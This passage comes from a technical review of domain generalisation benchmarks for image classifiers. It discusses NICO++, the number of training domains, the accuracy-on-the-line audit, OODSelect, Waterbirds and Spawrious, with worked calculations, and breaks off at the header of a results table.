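In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) instead criticise existing benchmarks for having too few domains and for including some that have too little in common. They searched the web for phrases like "dog sitting on grass" and kept about 232,000 of more than a million photos, each checked by two people. The photos show 80 kinds of object. All kinds share ten domains, such as grass, water, winter and dim light, and each kind has ten more of its own.

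They measure covariate shift, a change in which images occur, and concept shift, a change in the label that a given image should receive. If all classifiers are allowed and the loss simply counts mistakes, covariate shift is

$$M_{\mathrm{cov}}=\frac12\int|p_{\mathrm{tr}}(x)-p_{\mathrm{te}}(x)|\,dx.$$

Concept shift is the share of images on which the correct labelling rules of the training and test domains disagree. This share can differ between training and test images, so there is a larger value, $M_{\mathrm{cpt}}^{\max}$, and a smaller one, $M_{\mathrm{cpt}}^{\min}$. Under mild conditions on the loss and the model class, a model with training error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}$ has a test error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{te}}$ between these limits:

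$$M_{\mathrm{cpt}}^{\max}-M_{\mathrm{cov}}-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\mathrm{te}}\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\mathrm{tr}}+M_{\mathrm{cov}}+M_{\mathrm{cpt}}^{\min}.$$

The lower limit matters more for a benchmark. If familiar images have different labels in the test domain, a model that has learned the training labels must get those images wrong, whichever algorithm trained it. Covariate shift widens the range of possible test errors, so algorithms have room to differ. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark has much covariate shift and little concept shift.

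| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift (larger value) |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.505 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.192 |

The PACS figures can't be taken at face value. They imply that a model that fits its training data perfectly has a test error of at least 0.537 − 0.325 = 0.212, or at most 79% accuracy, but ERM reaches 85.5% in DomainBed. The two studies divide the domains differently, but the discrepancy more likely comes from how Zhang and colleagues estimate concept shift. They replace each correct labelling rule with a model trained on the domains in question. When a model trained on sketches fails on photos, this counts as a disagreement about labels, even though the correct label for a horse is the same in both. The estimate therefore includes ordinary failure to generalise, which better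 algorithms should reduce.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) provides some independent support for low concept shift in NICO++. It tests methods that predict how accurate a model will be on new data. Almost all of them ranked models well on NICO++, but only two did on DomainNet, and the paper attributes this to a shift in the images rather than in the labels.

NICO++ also makes comparisons more precise. When Zhang and colleagues retrained ERM with new random seeds, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points on NICO++, against 0.82 on PACS. With two test domains at a time, ERM averaged 77.4% and CORAL 78.6%, while IRM and GroupDRO stayed within 0.2 points of ERM. CORAL's lead is about ten times its standard error if the seeds are the only source of noise. Unlike DomainBed's repeats, these runs don't include variation from the hyperparameter search. The best method, EoA, which combines several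 models and averages each one's weights over training, reached 79.2%. A model trained on the target domains reached 89.3%, so EoA closed about a sixth of the gap between ERM and that model.

How the photos are split also affects how far algorithms beat ERM. In one split, the main surroundings of one kind of object in training can be the main surroundings of another kind at test, so surroundings can act as a shortcut. StableNet, which reweights training examples to break the link between objects and surroundings, beat ERM by 3.2 points on this split and by 0.2 points on a split without this problem. EoA beat ERM by about two points on both.

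### The label given the image and the label given the shortcut

The call for little concept shift is compatible with other researchers' wish for correlations to change between training and test. Concept shift is a change in how the label relates to the whole image, whereas correlation shift is a change in how the label relates to the shortcut alone. If a sandy background becomes a sign of cows, the correlation has shifted, but the labelling rule has not changed because a cow on a beach is still a cow.

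If a digit's shape always determines its label in the toy dataset, and colour matches the label in 90% of training images and 10% of test images, concept shift is 0, because the label for a given shape and colour never changes. Correlation shift is still 0.8, because the relationship between colour and label does change. Covariate shift is also 0.8, because images whose colour matches their shape fall from 90% of the data to 10%. A dataset can therefore reverse a shortcut and still meet Zhang and colleagues' criteria.

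Colored MNIST does not meet them, because a quarter of its labels are flipped. The best rule in training predicts the label from colour, and the best rule in the reversed domain predicts the opposite label for every image, so concept shift is at its maximum of 1.

However, removing the flipped labels would also mean that ERM's objective no longer favours colour. A network may still rely on colour if it learns colour faster and the training data contain few exceptions, but that depends on the network and the amount of data. If a benchmark has no concept shift and its training data cover the images that appear at test, ERM's objective itself cannot cause a failure.

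### Are there too few training domains?

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, blame the number of domains instead. DomainBed's datasets have between three and six each. Their theorem concerns excess error, the extra mistakes an algorithm makes compared with the best possible classifier. With $E$ training domains and unlimited images from each, even the best algorithm has, in the worst case, an excess error of at least

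$$c\,\min\!\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of distinct inputs, $h$ is a lower limit on how strongly the domains lean towards one label, and $c$ is an unspecified constant. In the worst case behind the proof, domains can disagree about the label of the same input, and the algorithm has to work out which label is more common across domains. Each domain gives an input only one label, so more images from the same domain don't help. If the domains are almost evenly split, halving this minimum error takes four times as many domains.

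It is doubtful how far this applies to DomainBed. The worst case is concept shift, where the same input has different labels in different domains, and this hardly happens in PACS. The theorem also requires at least as many domains as the VC dimension of the model class, a measure of flexibility that is far above six for deep networks. Most importantly, a limit that applies to every algorithm may explain why all scores are low, but not why they are so close together.

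Wang and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained nine algorithms on up to 192 versions of Colored MNIST, each with its own random link between colour and label, and tested them on digits whose colour was uninformative. With training-domain validation, ERM rose from 67.0% with four domains to 74.4% with 192, close to the 75% possible from shape. IRM rose from 55.0% to 72.9% and CORAL from 65.9% to 74.4%. More domains improved every algorithm but left the best ones nearly tied with ERM. MLDG, which trains on simulated domain changes, had the highest accuracy of the six algorithms in the main results, 0.2 points above ERM.

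ERM improves here because the correlations between colour and label are drawn evenly from all strengths, positive and negative. They cancel out as domains accumulate, so pooled training stops favouring colour. The only other dataset in the experiment was Rotated MNIST, because it is hard to create new domains for photographs. WILDS provides some evidence from real data, since CORAL also trails ERM on its molecule dataset, which has by far the most domains of any WILDS dataset.

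*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) varied the number of training domains on PACS, Office-Home and a set of digits. More domains usually reduced the gap between test and training error, though not clearly for photos in PACS or clip art in Office-Home. A smaller gap can also come from higher training error, so it doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

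More domains would not remove every difference between algorithms either. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a model with an error of 0.3 in every domain to one with no errors in half of the domains and an error of 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second, however many domains it is trained on, because its average error is only 0.25, while an algorithm that minimises the highest error in any domain would select the first.

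### Predicting the best algorithm from the dataset

If the best algorithm depends on the kind of shift, users need to know which kind to expect. Ye and colleagues suggest using their estimates to choose an algorithm, but these require labelled images from the test domain, which are unavailable in domain generalisation. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) try to predict the best algorithm from properties of the training data.

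OOD-Chameleon resampled CelebA into 720 small classification tasks that differ in size, in how unequal the classes are, and in how strongly an attribute such as lipstick correlates with the label. On each task, it trained models with ERM, GroupDRO and three simpler methods: undersampling, which discards examples from large groups; oversampling, which repeats examples from small groups; and logits adjustment, which requires a wider margin for rare groups. A method counted as suitable if its worst-group error was within five points of the best. A small network, the selector, then learned to predict which methods are suitable from the dataset's size, its input dimension, three measures of imbalance, and how easily a model can use the attribute as a shortcut.

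Jiang and Teney trained the selector on 80% of the CelebA tasks and tested it on the rest and on tasks from MetaShift, which has photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. It chose a suitable method 75% of the time on CelebA and 81% on MetaShift, compared with 29% and 33% for random choice. The table shows the average worst-group error with a ResNet-18 backbone.

| Method used | CelebA | MetaShift |
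|---|---|---|
| ERM for every task | 57.8 | 47.1 |
| GroupDRO for every task | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| Undersampling for every task | 49.8 | 40.1 |
| The selector's choice | 47.7 | 39.0 |
| The best method for each task | 44.9 | 36.4 |

The selector beats every fixed choice, but undersampling every time achieves most of the same gain over ERM, with 8.0 of the 10.1 points on CelebA and 7.0 of the 8.1 on MetaShift. This comparison slightly favours undersampling, because it could be identified as the best fixed choice only after the results were known. The fixed method that had done best on the selector's training tasks scored 51.3 on CelebA and 42.4 on MetaShift.

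A simple decision tree worked almost as well as the network, and its rules are readable. It favours undersampling when shifts are severe and the dataset is not too small, logits adjustment when shifts are large and data is scarce, and ERM or oversampling when shifts are mild.

These rules apply to a narrower problem than DomainBed's. The tasks have two classes and one known shortcut with two values, and the test data contain every combination of class and shortcut value in equal numbers. This is closer to subpopulation shift than to the shift caused by a hospital's unfamiliar scanner. IRM and CORAL are also not among the candidate algorithms. Jiang and Teney propose testing on real-world data such as WILDS next.

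## The accuracy-on-the-line audit: which benchmarks penalise shortcuts

OoD-Bench and NICO++ estimate a dataset's shift from its images. Another approach is to look at how trained models behave. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy of more than 3,000 models. On most of its datasets, models that were better in-distribution were also better out-of-distribution, and the relation was close to a straight line. A shortcut that helps in the training domains and hurts in the test domain should produce the opposite pattern, because the models that rely on it most should have high in-distribution accuracy and low out-of-distribution accuracy.

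### A straight line through thousands of models

Miller and colleagues trained many models on the same data, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. They tested each model on new examples from the training distribution and on a shifted test set, then plotted it as a point with in-distribution accuracy on one axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the other. They rescaled both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The transform maps an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. The points lie closer to a straight line on these axes than on untransformed ones.

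The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in out-of-distribution scores that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photos in ten classes.

| Training data | Test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a later imitation of it | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
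| iWildCam, pretrained models | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, regularisation, training length or share of the data used for training (from 1% to 80%) moved it along the line but not away from it. Pretraining on ImageNet raised both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On FMoW, the pretrained models stayed on the same line as those without pretraining, while on iWildCam they formed a different one.

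A line like this would explain much of the near-tie between algorithms. If ERM and a rival both lie on it, their out-of-distribution scores can differ only as far as their in-distribution scores do. ERM directly optimises in-distribution accuracy, so it is hard to beat, and a rival on the line that gives up some of that accuracy to avoid a shortcut also loses out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test of robustness, in which a new technique should produce models above the line that ERM models form.

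Some shifts produced no clear line. On Camelyon17, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. When the researchers added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, $R^2$ was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines appear. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input is a normal variable in $d$ dimensions with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. At test, the mean vector $\mu$ changes to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation changes to $\gamma\sigma$. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of $\Delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

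$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The factor $\alpha$ weakens all the useful features equally, which lowers every classifier's accuracy predictably. The random direction hardly matters when $d$ is large, because it is almost perpendicular to the features the classifier has learned to use. Reversing a shortcut is a different kind of shift, since it changes one of the features that the models use and leaves the others unchanged.

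### When a shortcut costs accuracy

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, take the line as evidence against the benchmarks. They argue that in many popular benchmarks, no shortcut changes enough to hurt a model that uses it.

Their alternative is a well-specified split, a division into training and test data on which the best predictor that uses the shortcut does worse at test than the best predictor that ignores it:

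$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f_{\text{all features}})<\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f_{\text{stable features}}).$$

Each predictor is the best of its kind on the training distribution. Colored MNIST meets the definition only when the −90% domain is held out, because ERM already learns the digit's shape when either of the other two is.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), gives two ways for a shift to qualify. The shortcut's relation to the label can reverse at test time, or the shortcut's signal-to-noise ratio can fall far enough. The required fall can be calculated for a classifier with just two features, an example that comes from neither paper.

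Suppose a stable feature and a shortcut each have mean $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the label, and unit variance. Their errors are independent. The best training classifier adds the two features and predicts the sign of the sum. At test, let the mean of the shortcut be $m$ times the label. The sum then has mean $1+m$ times the label and variance 2, so its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+m}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

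while the stable feature alone always scores $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%.

| Shortcut at test | $m$ | Sum of both features | Stable feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as in training | 1 | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| half as strong | 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| break-even point | 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| uninformative | 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| reversed | −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

In the second row, the classifier that uses the shortcut loses 6.5 points between training and test but is still the better choice. The shortcut has become less reliable, but it still carries information that the stable feature lacks. A drop in ERM's accuracy therefore does not show that ERM was wrong to use the shortcut. Using the shortcut is the worse choice only when $m$ is below $\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$.

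The threshold is demanding for other shortcuts too. If the shortcut's mean in training is $k$ times the label, the best training classifier gives it weight $k$. Using it does harm only once its mean has fallen below a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

of the training value. This fraction is always less than one half, so the shortcut must lose more than half of its strength. One that is three times as strong as the stable feature must lose 76%. (A shortcut can also fade by becoming noisier. In the case with equal features, its standard deviation would have to grow by more than 73%.)

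Real features are neither normally distributed nor independent, so these numbers do not carry over to photographs. But they suggest why an ordinary change of hospital or camera may leave a benchmark misspecified even though the shortcut has visibly weakened.

### What a line can and cannot prove

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation under the conditions that make a split suitable for testing reliance on shortcuts. The example with an uninformative shortcut, $m=0$, shows why. The sum scores 92.1% in-distribution and 76.0% at test, while the stable feature scores 84.1% on both. The sum is better in-distribution and worse at test, so no rising line can pass through both points. If a plot contains both kinds of model and every point is close to a rising line, relying on the shortcut cannot be lowering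 test accuracy by much.

The argument needs both kinds of model. Suppose instead that every model weights the two features equally, and that the models differ only in how much random error their training has left in the sum. Then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})=\frac{1+m}{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}).$$

This is a perfect line with a positive slope for any $m$ above −1, including values at which the split is well-specified. With $m=0$, a model on the line with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy has 69.1% test accuracy. The classifier that uses only the stable feature has the same in-distribution accuracy, but its test accuracy is 15 points higher.

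A plot of ERM models alone may therefore look reassuring because the models all share the same shortcut. Miller and colleagues limit their conjecture about exact lines to ERM models, and note that one can construct models off the line. A plot meant to test whether a benchmark penalises a shortcut should include some models known to ignore it, such as the greyscale model for Colored MNIST. Nobody knows how to build such a model for most photographs, because nobody has a list of the shortcuts.

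A missing line also does not mean that a split is well-specified. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with nuisance features (inputs that don't help with the task) can break the positive correlation or even reverse it. The scatter on Camelyon17 also has several possible explanations. Miller and colleagues suggest that one may be the similarity of images from the same slide or hospital, because a test set of near-copies behaves like a much smaller test set.

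### Correlations on the standard splits

Salaudeen and colleagues report that most state-of-the-art benchmarks show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's account of the research, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the researchers applied their conditions to image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and to comments in CivilComments.

A companion study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports correlations for seven splits, five of them on data from these two benchmarks' image collections. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the architecture, pretraining, hyperparameters and data augmentation. Pearson's correlation measures how close the probit-transformed accuracies are to a line, and Spearman's compares only the order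 of the models. Both run from −1 to 1.

| Dataset and test domain | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photos | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Terra Incognita, camera L46 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

All seven correlations are positive, which fits the audit's conclusion, but not all are strong. On PACS the line accounts for about two thirds of the variation ($0.81^2\approx0.66$), so algorithms with equal in-distribution accuracy can still differ out of distribution. Salaudeen and colleagues count any Pearson correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line in this study, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. The two-model argument is weak when the correlation is that low.

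The gap between the two columns also matters. Some very weak models that fail on both test sets can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the good models' rankings on the two sets are unrelated. Suppose that out-of-distribution scores scatter around a line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the probit scale, which is about five points at 90% accuracy. If the models' in-distribution accuracies are spread evenly on that scale from 60% to 99%, the correlation is about 0.89. If they are spread from 90% to 95%, it is only about 0.33, even though the scatter around the line is the same.

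DomainBed compares algorithms that share a backbone and mostly have similar accuracy, so a correlation measured over a narrow accuracy range is more relevant to it. A correlation across models ranging from a tiny network to a large transformer is weaker evidence about whether two such algorithms must perform equally well. The choice of models also matters in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Teney and co-workers sampled a more diverse set of models and found that some real datasets do not have a strong positive correlation.

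Camelyon17 shows most clearly that accuracy on the line can depend on the models and the test hospital. Miller and colleagues found no precise line there, but the larger pool of models gives Pearson correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for its two test hospitals. Labelling the benchmark simply as having or lacking accuracy on the line would hide this variation.

The positive correlations here agree with OoD-Bench's finding of almost no correlation shift in PACS, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17. For ImageNet-V2, however, OoD-Bench estimated a correlation shift almost as large as that of Colored MNIST. Miller and colleagues' $R^2$ of 0.996 on the same test set makes it unlikely that the shift does much harm to models that rely on those correlations. Either the estimate is too high, as the small number of images per class already suggested, or the correlations changed without becoming misleading.

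Whether CivilComments appears to penalise shortcuts can depend on the metric as well as the data. Its Pearson correlation of 0.98 is for average accuracy, whereas GroupDRO's 14-point lead over ERM in WILDS is for accuracy on the worst demographic group.

### OODSelect: searching for the examples that better models get wrong

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* looks for out-of-distribution failures without group labels. Its method, OODSelect, starts with a table of which models classify which test examples correctly. It then searches for a subset of those examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

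Let $a$ be the list of the models' in-distribution accuracies and $b(s)$ the list of their accuracies on the selected examples, both on the probit scale. Each test example $j$ gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. For a chosen subset size $S$, the method minimises

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(a,b(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The first term favours examples that reverse the usual relation, and the second keeps the subset at the chosen size. The search adjusts the weights by gradient descent until almost all of them are close to 0 or 1. It cannot try every possible subset, so a larger one may exist. It may also find no such subset if the better models do better on nearly every example.

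For each test set, the next table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues report with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower. The percentages are calculated from the published sizes.

| Test set | Size | Selected | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
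| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The most striking result is for chest X-rays, where models trained on four public collections were tested on a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Models that were better in-distribution were usually better across all the test images too, but they were usually worse on a selected 77% of them. Their gains on the remaining 23% must therefore more than offset their losses. For example, a better model that loses two points on the selected 77% has to gain almost seven on the rest to break even.

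In Terra Incognita, the reversal is stronger in smaller subsets, and with 1,000 images the correlation is −0.77. Typical selected images show bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The excluded images look more like the training data, with the animal centred and in daylight.

### Checks against merely hard or noisy examples

With thousands of examples to choose from, a search can find a pattern that exists only by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to tune the search and 20% to calculate the published correlations. A pattern peculiar to the first group of models would disappear in the last. Related architectures could still make the groups too similar, so the researchers also ran a check that kept each architecture family, such as ResNets, within a single group. This changed the strength of the correlations but not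 the conclusion.

They also compared the examples OODSelect chose with random subsets and with the most frequently misclassified examples. For the chest X-rays, random subsets kept a correlation of about 0.85 once they were reasonably large. With 10,000 images, the correlation was −0.37 for the most frequently misclassified X-rays and −0.99 for those OODSelect chose. Difficulty alone does not explain that result, because an image that every model gets wrong contributes nothing to the correlation.

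The same comparison gives weaker evidence on VLCS. With 800 images, the subset OODSelect chose has a correlation of −0.33 (standard error 0.16), and the subset of most misclassified images has a correlation of −0.23 (standard error 0.18). At this size, OODSelect has not clearly found anything beyond hard images.

Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions don't change with Spearman's correlation, which a few extreme models cannot dominate. That holds for the chest X-rays and CivilComments, but on PACS and at hospital 5 the subsets in the table have positive Spearman correlations. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy there mostly have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too, and some unusual models probably pull the Pearson correlation below zero. The largest subset with a Spearman correlation below −0.3 has 15,000 images (10% of the test set) for hospital 5 and 20 images for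 PACS.

Wrong labels are harder to rule out. In a task with two classes, a model that recognises the true condition in 90% of mislabelled images is marked right on only 10% of them, so better models score worse on these images. Testing on held-out models would not expose this, since they would make the same "mistakes". If better models have the same advantage in recognising the true condition on mislabelled and correctly labelled images, more than half of a subset would have to be mislabelled to reverse the relation, which is implausible for 55,000 X-rays. Fewer wrong labels could reverse it if good and bad models did about equally well on the rest of the subset. In a subset of a few hundred images, label errors are a serious possibility.

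### Whether the selected subsets match a real deployment

Even if a reversal is real, it may occur only in a set of patients that no hospital would ever see together. The records that come with the chest X-rays allow a partial check of this. The selected patients differ from the full test set in sex, race, the presence of medical devices and a category of pleural conditions (those of the lining around the lungs). But this category accounts for 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set, which is a modest difference given that the correlation changes from strongly positive to negative. The proportion of images without any finding is almost the same, at 39% against 38%.

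For the datasets without such records, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe how the selected images differ. The descriptions for PACS include "extreme weather conditions", which is odd for a test domain of simple sketches. The researchers consider this approach inconsistent. They argue that a shortcut need not be something a person can name, and point out that AI systems can predict a patient's race from an X-ray using features nobody has identified. That is a fair defence of the statistics, but it does not help a hospital tell whether its patients resemble those in the selected images.

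The subsets also depend partly on the models used to find them. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text and can classify without training on the dataset, had positive correlations on the selected images, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as robustness. The ordinary and selected images may both be new to such models, or both may have been in their training data. In either case, the split would not separate familiar data from new data, as it did for the original models.

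### If real shifts rarely reverse a shortcut

A defender of the standard benchmarks can accept the audit's finding but reject its criticism. If shortcut correlations seldom reverse across hospitals, cameras and photo collections, they should also seldom reverse in a benchmark built from those sources. ERM's good score would then accurately reflect its performance in deployment. Salaudeen and colleagues mention a version of this view, in which a correlation that holds in aggregate is not spurious.

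The worked example shows that the disagreement depends on whether average or worst-case accuracy matters more. Suppose the shortcut keeps its full strength at nine of ten hospitals and reverses at the tenth. The classifier that uses both features averages 87.9% over the ten, and the one that uses only the stable feature averages 84.1%. At the tenth hospital, the first classifier is no better than chance and trails the second by 34 points. The stable classifier has the higher average only if the shortcut reverses at more than 19% of hospitals. ERM is therefore the better choice here for average accuracy, but the worse one for patients at the tenth hospital.

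The exception can also occur within a single hospital. Stanford HAI describes a 2019 study of a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The tube is a good predictor wherever most of the X-rays show patients already under treatment. It fails for untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis, so the model can do harm without being moved to another hospital. On a test set with the same mix of patients as the training set, the model would still score well by detecting tubes.

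The near-tie between algorithms on a misspecified benchmark shows that ignoring shortcuts brings little or no gain on average over shifts like those in the benchmark. It is weak evidence about how the algorithms would compare where a shortcut fails. The audit cannot measure how often shortcuts fail in practice, because the benchmarks are not a random sample of deployments.

Evidence from another field supports the worry that a new test set may share its shortcuts with the training data. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about a text, for which earlier research had documented specific shortcuts. They measured how much each model relied on those shortcuts and compared this with its results on various out-of-distribution datasets. The datasets varied enormously in how well they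 indicated shortcut reliance, and some were worse indicators than plain in-distribution evaluation. The researchers attribute this partly to shortcuts shared by the training and test datasets. Because the shortcuts were known beforehand, the result does not depend on a search for unfavourable examples.

Even a benchmark that penalises shortcuts might not separate the algorithms if none of them can find the shortcut from the training domains. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this also contributes to the ties. In their account, Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds (photos of birds placed on land or water backgrounds) have simple shortcuts that shift strongly, which suits methods that compare domains or groups. DomainBed's photographs may have many subtle shortcuts, so the conditions they give for learning to remove a shortcut may not hold. A DomainBed-style dataset where ignoring the shortcuts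 clearly improved test accuracy could help distinguish this explanation from the audit's. Good algorithms should outperform ERM there if the audit's explanation is correct, but they should still tie if the shortcuts are too subtle to detect.

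## Waterbirds, Spawrious and SubpopBench: whether tests with built-in shortcuts agree

If the shortcuts in ordinary photographs are too many and too subtle to study, researchers can plant an obvious one. Waterbirds and Spawrious both use the background of a picture as the shortcut. SubpopBench scores many methods on Waterbirds and other datasets under the same conditions, so one can check whether the same methods score best across such tests.

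### Waterbirds: birds pasted onto land and water

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting birds from one photo collection onto scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

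On Waterbirds, a model that uses only the background correctly classifies 95% of images like those in training, but it gets every waterbird on land wrong. This failure barely lowers average accuracy, because waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data. Researchers therefore score Waterbirds by worst-group accuracy, which here is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

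Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM and GroupDRO in three ways:

| Training | ERM, average | GroupDRO, average | ERM, worst group | GroupDRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| stopped early | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |

The two methods' averages are always within a point of each other, so a benchmark that reported only averages would show another near-tie. In worst-group accuracy, GroupDRO's lead grows from 17 points in the top row to 79 in the bottom one, mostly because ERM gets worse. Comparing each method's best score gives a fairer measure of GroupDRO's advantage, which is 26 points.

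Unlike ERM, GroupDRO also gets the background label of every training image. All four Waterbirds groups occur in training, so the benchmark tests subpopulation shift and has no unseen domain.

Unlike in Colored MNIST, ERM's objective does not favour the shortcut in Waterbirds. The bird alone determines the label, so a network that recognised every bird would minimise the training error without using the background. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* tested how well ERM networks represent the birds by retraining only their last layer, on held-out images in which the link between bird and background is broken. ERM's features worked nearly as well as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts. With better choices of pretraining and architecture, worst-group accuracy reached 97%. The fault therefore lies largely in the weight the last layer gives to the background,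 and a strong backbone leaves little room for improvement on this dataset.

### Spawrious: generated dogs on exchanged backgrounds

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, wanted a harder test that also has an unseen domain. They used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place. Each prompt named a breed, a location and a time of day, and some also named a pose or fur colour. A second model captioned the images, and the researchers kept only the images whose captions contained key words such as "dog", which left about 152,000.

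In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of the images in one training domain and in 87% in the other. The remaining images of all four breeds share a neutral background. In the test domain, the breeds change places. This is the hard one-to-one setting:

| Breed | Usual training background | Other training images | Test background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | jungle | beach | mountain |
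| Dachshund | mountain | beach | snow |
| Labrador | snow | beach | desert |
| Corgi | desert | beach | jungle |

A model that relied on the background alone would get every test image wrong. A method like IRM might use the difference between 97% and 87% to learn that the background is a shortcut.

In the many-to-many version, two breeds share one set of backgrounds and the other two share another. In the hard setting, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches in one training domain and in snow in the other, while Labradors and corgis appear on mountains in the first and in deserts in the second. At test, the two pairs swap backgrounds.

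Unlike the one-to-one version, the many-to-many version has a shortcut that comparing the training domains cannot expose. In both domains, the background always shows which pair of breeds a dog belongs to. A model could identify the pair from the background and use the dog's appearance only to choose between the two breeds in that pair, and this rule would work perfectly in both domains.

Each version comes in easy, medium and hard settings. Lynch and colleagues set these levels by the accuracy of an ERM classifier and give no theoretical reason for the differences. Two of the six settings came from early experiments, and the other four from a random search through possible combinations. Grading difficulty by ERM's accuracy puts ERM at a slight disadvantage in the comparison that follows, because a setting can be labelled hard partly because ERM scored poorly on it by chance.

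The researchers tuned each method much as in DomainBed, with validation on the training domains. All methods reached 98 to 99% on new images from those domains. The table gives their accuracy on the test domain with a ResNet-50 backbone, except for the last column, which gives the average with the smaller ResNet-18.

| Method | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard | Average | Average, smaller backbone |
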